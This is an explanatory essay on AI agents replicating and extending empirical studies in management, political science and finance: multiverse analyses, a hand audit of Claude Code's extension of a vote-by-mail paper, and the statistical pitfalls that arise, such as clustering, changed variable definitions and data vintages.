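For each paper, one agent first reproduced the published estimates. A second listed every plausible analysis choice it could find, 138 to 266 options per paper. A third rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and set the method for calculating statistical significance before anyone had seen a result. A fourth ran about 100 to 250 combinations of options, and a fifth checked the fourth's code. The checks found five errors serious enough to invalidate results, including a placebo test that the real effect had contaminated. The agents had to resolve these errors before the results could be accepted.

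The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers, partly because Gao and Xiao had picked papers with enough data and code to make it possible. Gao and Xiao then counted how often the main claim survived, meaning that the estimate had the published sign and was significant at the 5% level. The table shows the results of 1,755 specifications. Two papers have two rows because the assessment scored two parts of their evidence separately.

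| Paper | Same sign as published | Same sign and significant | What the assessment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Effect about half the published size |
| B | 72% | 9% | A second research design gives stronger support |
| C | 95% | 3% | Original method understated the uncertainty |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | Main result holds |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% | Data cover only a selected group |
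| E | 22% | 0% | Effect comes from a faulty comparison |
| F, main evidence | 100% | 67% | Main result holds |
| F, secondary evidence | 68% | 20% | Depends on how the model represents the treatment |
| G | 95% | 17% | Borderline after data cleaning |
| H | 77% | 0% | Fails a test based on the random assignment |
| I | 64% | 10% | Groups were already diverging |
| J | 93% | 47% | "Effect" appears before the treatment |

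The effect usually kept its sign but often lost its statistical significance. For Paper C, significance depended mainly on how the standard error was calculated. The paper studied a treatment that reached whole areas at a time, but it had data on smaller units within each area. Units in the same area share a local economy, weather and other conditions. If an area does well for a reason unrelated to the treatment, its units do well together, so they don't provide independent evidence about the treatment.

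Researchers allow for this by clustering, which means calculating the standard error as if only whole groups were independent. Paper C clustered at a finer level than the one at which the treatment varied, and the rating agent judged this invalid. When the agents clustered by area, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) rose from below 0.001 to 0.150. A test that reshuffled which areas received the treatment gave a p-value of 0.305.

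The formula for agreeing analysts also explains the size of this change. Suppose each area contains 50 units, and the correlation between the errors of units in the same area is only 0.1. The 50 units then provide as much information as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 8.5, independent units, and the correct standard error is 2.4 times the one that ignores the correlation. A t-statistic of 3.5 falls to 1.44, and its p-value rises from below 0.001 to 0.15.

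The choice did not change Paper C's estimate. Across the 176 specifications, the median estimate was about 1.2 times the published one, and 95% had the same sign. The data still point in the reported direction, but chance is a much more plausible explanation than the paper suggested, and a rerun would not have revealed this.

Paper E had a more basic problem. It studied a treatment that places adopted at different times, and its method partly compared places that were just adopting it with places that already had. If the treatment is still changing the earlier adopters, they are a poor guide to what would have happened without it. The published effect came entirely from these comparisons. In the specifications that excluded them, 78% of the estimates had the opposite sign, although hardly any were significant.

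### Why a true effect can fail

The survival rate is not the probability that the claim is true, since a real effect can fail in many valid specifications just because they use less data. Suppose an effect is real and the full sample gives a t-statistic of 2.5. A specification that drops half the sample might give the same estimate, but its standard error would be about 1.4 times as large. Its t-statistic would be about 1.8, and the claim would count as having failed. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that a low survival rate can reflect low statistical power, sensitivity to choices, or both.

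The rate also depends on how many specifications in the grid use each option. In Paper A, the claim survived in 58% of specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. About half of the specifications were in each group, so the overall rate was 30%. If three-quarters had used the published definition, the rate would have been 44%, with no change in the data or the evidence. Reporting the two rates separately is more informative because readers can then consider which definition better fits the claim.

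A false claim can also hold up in many specifications. Paper J's result was significant in 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment happened. Something other than the treatment probably produced the difference, and most of the specifications shared this problem.

The survival rate is therefore most useful for finding which choice a result depends on. If a claim holds only with one definition or one way of clustering, its authors should have to defend that choice. Gao and Xiao found that authors often did not discuss the choices that mattered most. In five of the ten papers, an explicit claim about robustness was wrong on the paper's own data.

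### Who decides which choices are valid

The results of any multiverse depend on which choices count as defensible, and in this one an AI agent decided which did. People reviewed the target claims before each run and read the final reports, but they did not change any of the agents' ratings.

Gao and Xiao used Claude models for the first assessment. To see how much the ratings depended on the model, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the whole assessment without seeing the first one. The ratings agreed 66% of the time on the options that Gao and Xiao could match between the two assessments. The overall verdicts agreed for six of the ten papers.

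The other four differed sharply. The survival rate of Paper D's main result went from 78%, the highest in the table, to 0%. Paper H went from 0% to 38%, Paper A from 30% to 0%, and Paper I from 10% to 46%. For A, D and H, the two models differed mainly on how to calculate significance. For Paper D, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that the policy change had affected too few separate units for any p-value to be informative. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, reached the same conclusion about Paper D and also approved none of the proposed p-values for Paper A.

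The two assessments of Paper I differed for another reason. The paper's two groups had been on different trends before the treatment, and the first assessment adjusted for this in every specification. GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed the adjustment, so its assessment was far more favourable to the paper.

The evidence so far can't show which model rates options better, because nobody knows which of the ten claims are true. Gao and Xiao say ten papers are too few to estimate how often the method raises false alarms. They also did not draw the ten at random, so the survival rates don't estimate how fragile management research is. Their later finance study covers 324 papers but again relies on a single agent to rate the choices.

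Gao and Xiao recommend combining the options that several models propose. Doing so would have added the missing adjustment to Paper I but would not settle how to test significance in Paper D. Until someone who knows the design can resolve that question, a report on Paper D should give both 78% and 0% and explain the ruling behind each.

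## One extension checked by hand: voting by mail, 1996–2024

Comparing AI analysts with one another shows how much they differ, but finding out which of them is right requires someone to do the same work separately. In January 2026 the political scientist Andy Hall had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replicate a 2020 study of voting by mail he had co-written and extend it from 2018 to 2024. Graham Straus, a doctoral student, then rebuilt the extension by hand. Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, conclude that the agent did "a remarkably good job" of extending the main results. The agent's numbers were close to Straus's, but because California law had changed, the regression no longer tested quite the same claim as the 2020 study.

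### Counties that switched at different times

Thompson, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked whether universal mail voting, in which officials mail every registered voter a ballot and cut back traditional polling places, helps either party. Their paper is titled *Universal Vote-by-Mail Has No Impact on Partisan Turnout or Vote Share*. Comparing states with and without the policy would mislead, because the states that adopted it already leaned Democratic and were moving further that way. The researchers instead studied California, Utah and Washington, where counties adopted the policy at different times. Most of Washington's counties had switched by 2010, and Utah's began in 2012. In California, five of the 58 counties switched in 2018 under the state's Voter's Choice Act (VCA).

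This design is called difference-in-differences. If Democrats gain 4 points in counties that switch and 1 point in counties of the same state that don't, the estimated effect is 3 points. With many counties and elections, a regression does the same job:

outcome = β × VBM + county effect + state-by-election effect + error

The outcome might be the Democratic share of the two-party vote in one county at one election. VBM is 1 if the county has universal mail voting at that election and 0 if it doesn't. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, and the state-by-election effect accounts for anything that shifts a whole state at once, such as a popular candidate. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of universal mail voting.

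The method assumes that, without the policy, the counties that switched would have followed the same path as the others. That would be wrong if the counties that switched were already becoming more Democratic. Thompson and colleagues therefore also ran versions that let each county follow its own straight-line (linear) or curved (quadratic) trend.

Without the trends, universal mail voting appeared to raise the Democratic vote share by 2.8 percentage points. The estimate fell to 1.1 points with linear trends and 0.7 with quadratic ones. The Democratic share had been rising in these counties before they switched, and the "effect" in the elections just before adoption was nearly as large as the one after it. Thompson and colleagues concluded that even the small remaining effect probably reflected a leftover trend. The estimated increase in overall turnout was about 2 points in all three versions.

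The regression table alone thus does not establish the finding of no partisan effect. The estimate is 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.3, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.3 points and excludes zero. The finding depends on the estimate being small and on the judgement that trends explain what remains.

Thompson and colleagues put more weight on a different outcome, the share of voters who were registered Democrats. They measured it from individual voter records in California and Utah. With county trends, the estimate was 0.1 points, with an upper limit of about 0.3. This was the most precise evidence in the study, but the audit compared old and new estimates only for vote share and turnout.

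### An hour's work for the agent

Hall did very little of the work. He told Grossmann (2026), in *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, that the ordinary chat version of Claude read the article and its public files and wrote a long set of instructions, including web addresses for the new data. Claude Code then followed them one module at a time, testing each module and asking whether to continue. Hall mostly said yes. The agent finished in under an hour, and *The 100x Research Institution*, an article in Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, puts the cost at about $10. Hall thinks a very skilled graduate student would need two full days to do the same work.

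The agent first replicated the two main tables by translating the authors' code from Stata into Python and running it on their final dataset, a method between a rerun and a rebuild. All 12 coefficients matched exactly. The agent could see the published numbers, so leakage was possible, but Straus wrote separate code in R and got the same coefficients. However, Straus found 1,998 observations in the vote share analysis, while the published paper reports 1,881, probably because different statistics programs drop different rows. Comparing only the coefficients would miss this difference.

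The exact match showed only that the published coefficients follow from the authors' final dataset, because the agent did not reconstruct that dataset from the raw election records. Hall later described the result more broadly in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, writing that the match showed Claude could "automatically verify the original research".

The extension was the harder task because the agent had to find new data. It needed election results for 2020, 2022 and 2024, the number of voting-age citizens in each county, and the date when each California county adopted the VCA.

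### What Straus found

Straus had not been involved in the project before. He collected the new data without AI, loosely following the instructions Hall had given the agent, and went through the agent's code line by line.

The agent got the adoption date right for 29 of the 30 California counties that it recorded as adopters, though 30 cases are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. Five of the 30 had switched in 2018 and were already in the original data, so the agent probably had to find only about 25 dates. Its one mistake was to count Imperial County as having switched by 2024, when the county did not vote to adopt the VCA until July 2025. Straus had first made the same mistake because the state's website was confusing, and he corrected it only after reading a press release. If he had scored the agent against his first draft, all 30 dates would have appeared correct. A human reference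 standard can share the AI's errors when both rely on the same unclear source.

The agent's election results were accurate but incomplete. Where the agent and Straus both had data for a race, their vote shares and turnout figures correlated above 0.999. But the agent had not collected the 2020 and 2024 governor's races or the 2024 Senate races in Utah and Washington. It also left out California's 2021 vote on whether to recall the governor, which Straus included. The agent included Utah's 2022 Senate race by counting the independent Evan McMullin as a Democrat, which Straus chose not to do.

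The agent added 378 county results in total, and Straus added 611. The near-perfect correlation doesn't reflect this gap because it covers only the races that both collected.

The agent also changed the definition of turnout. Thompson and colleagues had divided all ballots cast by the number of citizens of voting age, while the agent counted only votes cast for president. This left out the 2022 midterm elections, even though the agent had already collected the vote totals and population figures needed to include them.

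The table compares the estimates, with standard errors in parentheses. A value of 0.01 means one percentage point. The last column uses a different definition of which counties have universal mail voting.

| Outcome and county trends | Original, 1996–2018 | Claude Code, 1996–2024 | Audit, same definition | Audit, all of California from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic share, no trends | 0.028 (0.011) | 0.024 (0.007) | 0.025 (0.007) | 0.027 (0.008) |
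| Democratic share, linear | 0.011 (0.004) | 0.006 (0.003) | 0.007 (0.003) | 0.009 (0.004) |
| Democratic share, quadratic | 0.007 (0.003) | 0.003 (0.003) | 0.004 (0.003) | 0.009 (0.004) |
| Turnout, no trends | 0.021 (0.009) | 0.026 (0.006) | 0.023 (0.005) | 0.022 (0.008) |
| Turnout, linear | 0.022 (0.007) | 0.020 (0.005) | 0.015 (0.005) | 0.022 (0.007) |
| Turnout, quadratic | 0.021 (0.008) | 0.021 (0.006) | 0.017 (0.005) | 0.022 (0.008) |

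The agent's estimates for the Democratic vote share were within 0.1 points of the audit's in all three versions when both used the same definition. Its turnout estimates were 0.3 to 0.5 points too high. With linear trends, its estimate of the turnout effect was a third larger than Straus's. The audit's summary reports only the version without trends, in which the two turnout estimates were closest.

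The missing races hardly mattered. By 2018 all but two counties in Utah and Washington had universal mail voting, and those two, both in Utah, switched by 2020. New results from these states therefore provide almost no direct evidence about the policy. They can only help the regression estimate each county's usual level and trend. This also limits the value of the races the agent did collect, since 379 of Straus's 611 new results come from Utah and Washington. The sample grew by 31%, but nearly all the new information about switching had to come from California.

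### The agent's own analyses

The agent did much worse when it went beyond the original study. It skipped the first follow-up in its instructions, which was to compare the effects before and after 2018. Instead it grouped counties by when they had adopted the VCA, and it analysed the Democratic vote share only in presidential elections. It also dropped the county trends from these later analyses, although including them had cut the estimated Democratic gain by three-quarters in the original study.

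Straus describes one of the agent's tables as a "kitchen sink" of robustness checks with little explanation. One check excluded the 2024 election, although the instructions had suggested excluding 2020, the pandemic year. The agent also produced an event study, which estimates the effect separately for each election before and after a county switches. The draft paper stated that this analysis included only counties that eventually adopted the VCA, but the code explicitly included counties that never did, and Straus could not establish exactly what the agent had done.

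Straus and Hall concede that these analyses may be free of obvious errors and would not look out of place in a political science paper. A reader might therefore not notice anything wrong with them. The agent also kept poor records of how it collected its data, which Straus and Hall think may be partly due to its instructions.

The analysis the agent skipped turned out to be the most important one, because the meaning of the main variable had changed after 2018.

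### When every county mails ballots

In the original data, adopting the VCA meant switching to universal mail voting in California. Counties that adopted it mailed every voter a ballot, while other counties mailed ballots only to voters who asked for one. That changed in 2020, when California responded to the pandemic by passing AB 860, which guaranteed every voter a mailed ballot for that year's general election. AB 37 later made the change permanent.

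The agent kept using VCA adoption to mark which counties had universal mail voting, so it recorded dozens of counties as lacking the policy in elections when every voter there received a ballot in the mail. From 2020 on, the regression compared two groups of counties that both mailed ballots to everyone and differed only in the VCA's other provisions, such as replacing polling places with a smaller number of voting centres.

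Suppose mailing ballots to everyone adds 2 points to the Democratic share. County A adopts the VCA in 2018, and County B never adopts it. In 2018, only County A gets the extra 2 points. In 2020, 2022 and 2024, both counties get them, so the gap between the two closes. The regression still codes only County A as having the policy in all four elections, so its estimate is the average of 2, 0, 0 and 0, or 0.5 points. Adding more elections would move the estimate even closer to zero and probably make it look more precise.

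A small estimate from the later years is therefore almost no evidence that mail ballots have no partisan effect. The two groups of counties should look alike after 2020 whether the effect is zero or large, because any effect would occur in both groups, so the likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is close to 1.

Straus noticed the problem and ran the regressions again, recording every California county as having universal mail voting from 2020. In the example, this would give the correct answer of 2 points. With the real data and quadratic trends, the estimated Democratic gain rose from 0.4 points to 0.9.

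For a claim that a policy has no effect, the most useful number is the largest effect the data have not ruled out. In the original study, the upper end of the 95% interval was about 1.3 points. The agent's extension appeared to lower it to 0.9, but correcting the definition raises it to 1.7, so the extended data rule out less than the original data did. A gain of 1.7 points in vote share would widen the margin between the parties by 3.4 points, which could easily decide a close race.

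The corrected estimate is not strong evidence of a Democratic advantage either. Straus points out that the new definition removes the main source of variation after 2020. No county switches after that year, so the regression must rely mostly on comparisons that were already in the original study. The only sizeable new change is in 2020, when the 53 remaining California counties switched together, leaving only the five that had switched in 2018 for comparison within the state. That comparison is reliable only if the policy's effect on those five had stopped changing, the same condition that applies in Paper E of Gao and Xiao's ten management papers.

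The missed opportunity is frustrating because the original study most needed more data in California. It had only five adopting counties there and one election after the switch, and its estimate with quadratic trends was −1.2 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +2.7. If the state had let its counties keep switching one by one, as planned, three more rounds of elections would have narrowed that interval considerably.

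### Before and after 2018

Straus also ran the comparison that the agent had skipped. The regression estimates the effect for elections up to 2018 and the change in that effect afterwards, and the sum of the two is the implied effect for the later years. The test must define the policy by VCA adoption, because under the corrected definition every county has universal mail voting after 2018, leaving no counties without it for comparison.

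| Outcome and county trends | Effect up to 2018 | Change after 2018 | Implied effect after 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic share, no trends | 0.028 | −0.009 (0.013) | 0.019 |
| Democratic share, linear | 0.009 | −0.010 (0.005) | −0.001 |
| Democratic share, quadratic | 0.009 | −0.019 (0.005) | −0.010 |
| Turnout, no trends | 0.026 | −0.013 (0.009) | 0.013 |
| Turnout, linear | 0.023 | −0.022 (0.009) | 0.001 |
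| Turnout, quadratic | 0.023 | −0.018 (0.009) | 0.005 |

With quadratic trends, the pooled estimate for the Democratic share is 0.4 points, but the separate estimates are a gain of 0.9 points in the earlier period and a loss of 1.0 in the later one. As in the earlier calculation, the pooled result could look stable even when the results for the new years differed from those for the old.

With linear trends, the estimated effect on turnout drops from 2.3 points to almost nothing. If mailing ballots raises turnout, the VCA counties' advantage should have mostly disappeared once every other California county started mailing ballots too. The same thing would happen if the 2018 turnout gain had been a fluke, so the drop doesn't count for or against the original finding.

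The change in meaning cannot fully explain the result for the Democratic share, because it should push the later effect towards zero, not to −1.0. The VCA's other provisions might have hurt Democrats slightly, or the counties that adopted it might have moved towards Republicans for unrelated reasons. The result might also come from fitting a separate curve to each county, since a curve that fits the earlier elections well can bend too far in the later ones. The loss appears only with quadratic trends, so it deserves little weight. Straus and Hall report the numbers without interpreting them.

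An AI analyst could detect the problem simply by running one of Thompson and colleagues' regressions on the new elections alone. They had found that switching added 14 to 19 percentage points to the share of a California county's votes cast by mail. If adopting the VCA raised that share much less in the new elections, or not at all, that would be a clear warning that the variable no longer measured the same policy. More generally, before an AI analyst extends a study of a policy, it should find out what happened in the places without the policy in each new year.

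### What the extension adds to the original finding

The extension confirms that the old coefficients follow from the old data, and that adding six years under the old definition leaves the overall estimates small. It adds very little to the evidence on whether mailing everyone a ballot favours Democrats. In the later years, it tests only whether VCA counties voted differently from other California counties when both mailed ballots to everyone. With county trends included, there is no sign that Democrats gained from the VCA in those years.

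Even without the new laws, the 2020 election would have been a poor test, because an effect found that year would not have contradicted Thompson and colleagues. They limited their claim to "normal times", when the alternative to voting by mail is an ordinary election at polling places, and warned that the effect might be quite different during the pandemic, depending on which party's supporters were more afraid to vote in person.

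Other research supports the original finding more directly. *The participatory and partisan impacts of mandatory vote-by-mail* (Barber and Holbein, 2020) combined three decades of county results with more than 40 million individual voting records, and found slightly higher turnout and no effect on election outcomes. But it studied Washington and Utah, two of the three states in the original study, so anything unusual about the counties that switched early there could have biased both results. Caltech's *Universal Voting-By-Mail Increases Voter Turnout for Both Major Parties* describes a later study that found a larger rise in turnout, three to four points, and again no evidence of a Democratic advantage.

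A better test would come from a state where some counties mail ballots to everyone and others still don't. Thompson and colleagues mention that Nebraska and North Dakota let only some counties hold all-mail elections. That would be the right comparison, though those counties might be too few or too unusual to settle the question.

### A favourable verdict from an original author

Straus and Hall say that a human would also have been likely to make the agent's mistakes in the replication and extension. Hall told Grossmann that most research assistants would also have followed the VCA definition without comment, and only an exceptional one would have pointed out a "conceptual issue with your instructions". This is probably fair to the agent, but Claude had written those instructions and Hall had approved them, and neither caught the problem at that stage.

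Straus and Hall's main caveat is that agents need expert oversight to produce new papers accurately. They also warn that they worked quickly and might find more mistakes. However, the summary at the front of their audit compares the agent's 0.3 points with Straus's 0.4 and leaves out the 0.9. In a later essay, Hall says that the extension found no systematic effect on the Democratic vote share, but does not mention the change in California law. A reader who saw only these two accounts would think that six more years of data had strengthened the original finding.

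Hall, an original author, set the task, knew the study and its data thoroughly, and had a stake in both the finding and the experiment. Hall also commissioned the audit and co-wrote its favourable summary, although Straus did the checking independently and reported the problems openly. Hall calls the project "a best case" for extending a paper, because it reused an existing method on well-organised government data. An agent working on a randomly chosen paper, for someone who had never seen the data, would probably do worse. But the experiment is almost a year old, and newer models may well avoid some of these mistakes.

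In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, Munger objects to Hall's broader plan to use AI to multiply research output a hundredfold. Munger argues that researchers gain expertise by doing research, and that AI-produced work will still need experts to check it. This case gives the argument some support, because Straus, who rebuilt the treatment data by hand, recognised that the VCA no longer identified the right counties.

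So far, other checks on the extension have found much less. Hall gave several other AI models general instructions to check it carefully, and none found the missing races or the error about Imperial County. More specific instructions might have helped, but Hall did not want to point the models towards mistakes he already knew about. About 70 people copied the project's public code and data, but when Hall later had Claude examine the copies, almost none contained new work.

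Hall told Grossmann in February 2026 that the next step would be to audit several more papers by hand, then have Claude Code and rival agents extend each one under different instructions. That would show how often agents get close to the human answer and which mistakes better instructions can prevent. The audits should include some papers in which a law or a definition changed partway through the study period, because an agent can score well on every number and still miss the change.

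## Re-estimating many studies on newer or substitute data

Straus could compare the agent's mail-voting data with records he had collected himself. Large projects now re-estimate hundreds of studies on data that differ from the originals, and checking them all by hand would take years. A mismatch may come from the data, the agent, the paper's description or the finding itself, and a count of failures doesn't distinguish these causes.

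### 324 finance papers

In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao had AI agents re-estimate the main claim of each of 324 finance and accounting papers. Every paper uses one of 13 natural experiments, which are outside events that affected some firms or investors but not others. In one, the American market regulator changed the rules on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for a random subset of stocks from 2005 to 2007. Researchers have reused these events many times to study different outcomes, so the papers are easier to compare than a random selection would be.

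Most of the papers came from an existing database of such studies. Of its 337 entries on the chosen experiments, 201 completed every step, mainly because the agents lacked the data for the others. Papers that rely on confidential or hand-collected data are therefore underrepresented.

The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, first looked for each paper's original data and code. They found replication packages for only 20 papers, and only eight of those packages included data. For the other papers, they rebuilt the dataset from the 2026 versions of databases, and separate agents checked it against the paper's sample rules and observation counts. The agents that built or reviewed the data could not regress any outcome on the event being studied, which stopped them from adjusting the sample until the published effect appeared.

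Another agent then estimated the paper's main result. If the estimate differed from the published number by more than 10%, and by more than rounding could explain, an auditor looked for mistakes in the data and code. The auditor could not try other specifications to get closer to the published number. The first estimate led to an audit for 271 of the 324 papers.

Gao and Xiao count a claim as reproduced if the new estimate has the published sign, has a p-value of at most 0.10 under the paper's own method, and differs from the published estimate by no more than 25%. For linear models, a difference of less than 0.10 standard deviations of the outcome is also close enough. Of the 305 claims that reported a tested effect in a particular direction, the agents reproduced 128, or 42%. The median gap between the new and published estimates was 46% of the published value. Among the 177 failures, 137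 had a p-value above 0.10 and 60 had the wrong sign.

Weak results are less likely to meet this criterion. Suppose small differences in the rebuilt data typically move a t-statistic by half a point in either direction and leave the standard error unchanged. A published t-statistic of 2 will then pass both the significance test and the 25% limit about 60% of the time, and one of 4 about 95% of the time. Claims with larger published t-statistics should therefore be easier to reproduce even if they are no more likely to be true, and the agents did reproduce them more often.

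### Newer vintages and substitute sources

A data vintage is the version of a database available at a given date. A provider may later correct entries, add firms or fill in their past records, so an analyst who follows a paper's instructions exactly can still get a different sample.

Whether the newer vintage of the data is better depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a statistics office first reports that the economy grew by 1.0% in a quarter and later revises this to 1.8%. A study of how investors reacted to the announcement should use the 1.0%, because that is the number they saw. A study of whether a tax cut raised growth should use the 1.8%. If a result disappears in the revised data, that is evidence against the tax study's finding, but for the investor study it probably means only that the analyst used the wrong vintage.

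An AI analyst may also mix data vintages when it supplies figures from memory. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested how well language models recall economic statistics. It found that the models blended first-release figures with later revisions and tended to treat some figures as available before their release date. An AI analyst should download every series, record the date, and never fill a gap from memory.

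The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a new data vintage is to run the original code on it. Suppose a paper reports an effect of 4.0, and an agent's code gives 2.5 on the 2026 data. If the original code also gives 2.5 on that data, the gap comes from the data. If it still gives 4.0, the gap comes from the agent's code. Gao and Xiao's agents could rarely have made this comparison because they had few of the original replication packages.

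For 77 of the 324 papers, the agents replaced at least one original data source with another. They reproduced 33% of the claims in these papers that had a direction and a published test, compared with 45% when they used only the original sources. But the two groups of papers cover different experiments, and when Gao and Xiao compared papers on the same experiment, the gap shrank from 12 points to 5 (standard error 7). Substitution may have lowered the reproduction rate by almost nothing or by well over 10 points.

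A substitute can hide a true effect in two ways. If it measures the supposed cause with random error, it pulls the coefficient towards zero. For example, if 60% of the substitute's variance reflects the variable of interest and the rest is noise, a true coefficient of 3.0 in a simple regression will come out at about 1.8, which is outside the 25% limit. Random error in the *outcome* leaves the coefficient correct on average but raises its standard error, so the claim is more likely to fail the significance test. Error in the outcome is probably the more common problem in these papers, because it is often easy to establish which firms a new law or a trading pilot covered.

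### Agent errors, vague papers and false findings

Among the failed claims for which both observation counts were available, the agents' count differed from the published one by more than 1% in 87% of cases. Such a difference is a useful warning, but it could come from a different data vintage, a misread filter or a vague description. Some claims matched even though the counts differed.

The agents caused some of the failures. For 115 of the 324 papers, reviewers still listed sample gaps they considered fixable when the process ended. Auditors examined the 271 misses, and in 201 of them they either found an error or left the miss unexplained. Because that figure combines both outcomes, we can't tell from it how often the agent was at fault.

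The agents reproduced 15 of 18 claims (83%) when they had some of the authors' materials, and 113 of 287 (39%) when they had none. Among papers on the same experiment, the gap was 46 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 22 to 71. The obvious explanation is that code contains details the article leaves out, such as which firms the authors dropped. But authors who share their materials may also do more careful work, and 18 papers are too few to separate the two explanations. Some authors had posted their code, but Gao and Xiao counted it as missing because the journal's website blocked the agents.

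False findings probably explain few of the mismatches. The agents mostly used data on the same firms and years as the original papers, so an accurate replication would reproduce even a strong result that arose by chance. A mismatch counts against the original only if the published number depended on an error, or on an unreported choice that the agents did not repeat.

The authors' materials also affect how strongly a failure to recover a published estimate suggests that the estimate is wrong. Suppose agents recover a correctly calculated estimate 50% of the time without the materials and 85% of the time with them, and recover an erroneous estimate 5% of the time either way. Without the materials, a failure is only 1.9 times as likely for an erroneous estimate as for a correct one. With them, it is 6.3 times as likely. Most of the project's failures occurred without the materials, so they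 are weaker evidence of error.

### What survived under other defensible choices

The agents also estimated each claim under a grid of alternative specifications, typically 192. On average, 25% of a claim's specifications kept the published sign with a p-value below 0.10. The median was 15%, and 23% of the claims had no such specification. Regardless of p-value, an average of 68% of specifications kept the published sign.

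If there were no effect, 10% of the specifications would have a p-value below 0.10 by chance, and half of those would have the published sign, so the average share would be 5%. The 16 papers that had reported *no* effect averaged 7%, close to that level. An average of 25% is clearly higher, but it doesn't show that most of the difference comes from true effects. Researchers had usually published these claims because they were significant in much the same data, and a chance result can stay significant in many alternative analyses of the data that produced it.

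The 25% also makes the published research look too fragile, because it partly reflects the quality of the agents' rebuilt data. The agents ran every specification on that data, so one mistake in the sample could spoil all 192. Claims that the agents had reproduced averaged 41%, compared with 14% for the others. The assessment of ten management papers largely avoided this problem because the agents had reproduced all ten.

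The reproduced claims alone give a better measure of fragility. When the agents estimated the paper's own specification but calculated significance by the method chosen for the grid, 81% of these claims remained significant. The average share fell to 64% when one analysis choice changed, and to 47% when three or more did. Some of this fall would occur even for true effects, because a claim had to be significant at the start to count as reproduced, so chance was more likely to weaken the result than strengthen it.

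For 50 of 306 claims, changing a single analytic choice cut the share of specifications that supported the result from at least half to at most a tenth. Among the papers in which any choice changed this share, the definition of the outcome mattered most in 21%, more often than any other choice.

Gao and Xiao argue that their measures are not just noise, because they vary with the characteristics of the papers. The share of specifications that supported a claim was 25 percentage points higher for claims from regression discontinuity designs, which compare cases just above and just below a cut-off, than for claims from difference-in-differences. It was 35 points higher for claims about an event's immediate effects than for claims about its more distant effects, though only eight papers studied immediate effects. These patterns do suggest that the measures are not just noise. But several of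 the characteristics, including large t-statistics and available code, also make a paper easier for an agent to rebuild, so the patterns do not show how much of the variation comes from whether the claims are true.

### Finding data that nobody has named

The papers usually named the databases that Gao and Xiao's agents had to look for. But replicating a result on new data may require an analyst to find a dataset the original study never used and decide whether it can test the study's claim.

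*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 19 observational studies from SCORE, the large replication programme in the social and behavioural sciences. Human teams had already tested one claim from each study on new data. Fourteen claims met the success criterion their teams had set in advance, and five did not.

The agents had to extract the claim's details from the paper and search the web for suitable new data. They then planned the analysis, wrote or repaired the code, ran it, and decided whether the result met the criterion. The researchers divided this work into 1,568 checkpoints so an agent could earn credit for the parts it did well. Agents based on four language models were good at designing and running analyses but struggled to find the data.

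The two results came from separate tests. In the analysis test, the researchers gave the agents prepared data, so a bad search could not spoil the later steps as it would in ordinary use. If an agent finds suitable data 40% of the time and then analyses them correctly 90% of the time, it will complete only 36% of its replications properly.

Choosing a dataset that looks suitable but isn't is more dangerous than failing to find one, because the mistake is harder to notice. Suppose a study finds that people who volunteer trust strangers more, and an agent finds a new survey that asks about trust in neighbours instead. The agent could analyse the survey without error, find no relationship, and report that the claim failed to replicate.

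The search scores may also understate what the agents could do, because the reference answers were links to the datasets that the human teams had used, and another dataset might have tested the claim just as well. Newer models may well be better at searching, but someone still has to judge whether a dataset measures the right thing in the right population.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared running code in its original language with translating it into Python first. Translated code crashed less often, but translation could lose information and produce wrong results. An analysis that runs to completion can thus be less reliable than one that crashes, because a crash alerts the analyst to a problem.

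### Did the effect fade, or was it never there?

Finance researchers often have new data because the databases they use keep adding years. Schwartz and colleagues describe a project by Muravyev (2026), who used a language-model pipeline to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 articles from three finance journals. Muravyev worked from the underlying databases instead of the authors' replication packages, and re-estimated 1,005 of the results on data from after the original sample period. Schwartz and colleagues give the project's scale but not its findings.

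Using only the later years avoids the main problem with pooled extensions, in which a strong old result can hide a weak new one. But the result then depends more on whether the agent reconstructed the original analysis correctly. If the agent misunderstood a variable, the effect may seem to disappear in the later years when the agent never measured it properly. Matching the published result on the original years first, as Muravyev's project set out to do, is a sensible safeguard. Some studies can't be tested on later years because they rely on a one-time event, such as a regulator's pilot in 2005.

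When a correctly measured effect is smaller in later years, the original estimate may have been a fluke or an exaggeration, or the effect may have been real and then faded. A single average for the later period often can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose an effect was estimated at 1.0 in the original sample and averages 0.5 over the next 20 years. The true effect may have been 0.5 all along, with luck inflating the original estimate, or it may have stayed at 1.0 for ten more years and then dropped to zero.

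Research on stock returns offers the most developed way to separate the two. A return predictor is a company characteristic, such as growth in inventories, that is supposed to forecast which shares will do well. Researchers measure its strength by the return from buying the shares it predicts will do well and short selling those it predicts will do badly. CXO Advisory's *Effects of In-sample Bias and Market Adaptation on Stock Anomalies* describes how McLean and Pontiff examined 97 published predictors both outside their original samples and after publication.

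If a predictor was partly luck, its return should drop as soon as the original sample ends. If it was real but investors read about it and traded it away, much of the drop should come after publication. McLean and Pontiff found that, compared with the original samples, returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. They treated the 26% as an upper limit on statistical bias and attributed the other 32 percentage points to investors who had learned from the research.

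Because these are averages, the size of the drop doesn't show whether any particular predictor was false. A fall of 26% would result if every predictor were exaggerated by about a quarter, or if about a quarter of them were complete flukes and the rest kept their full return.

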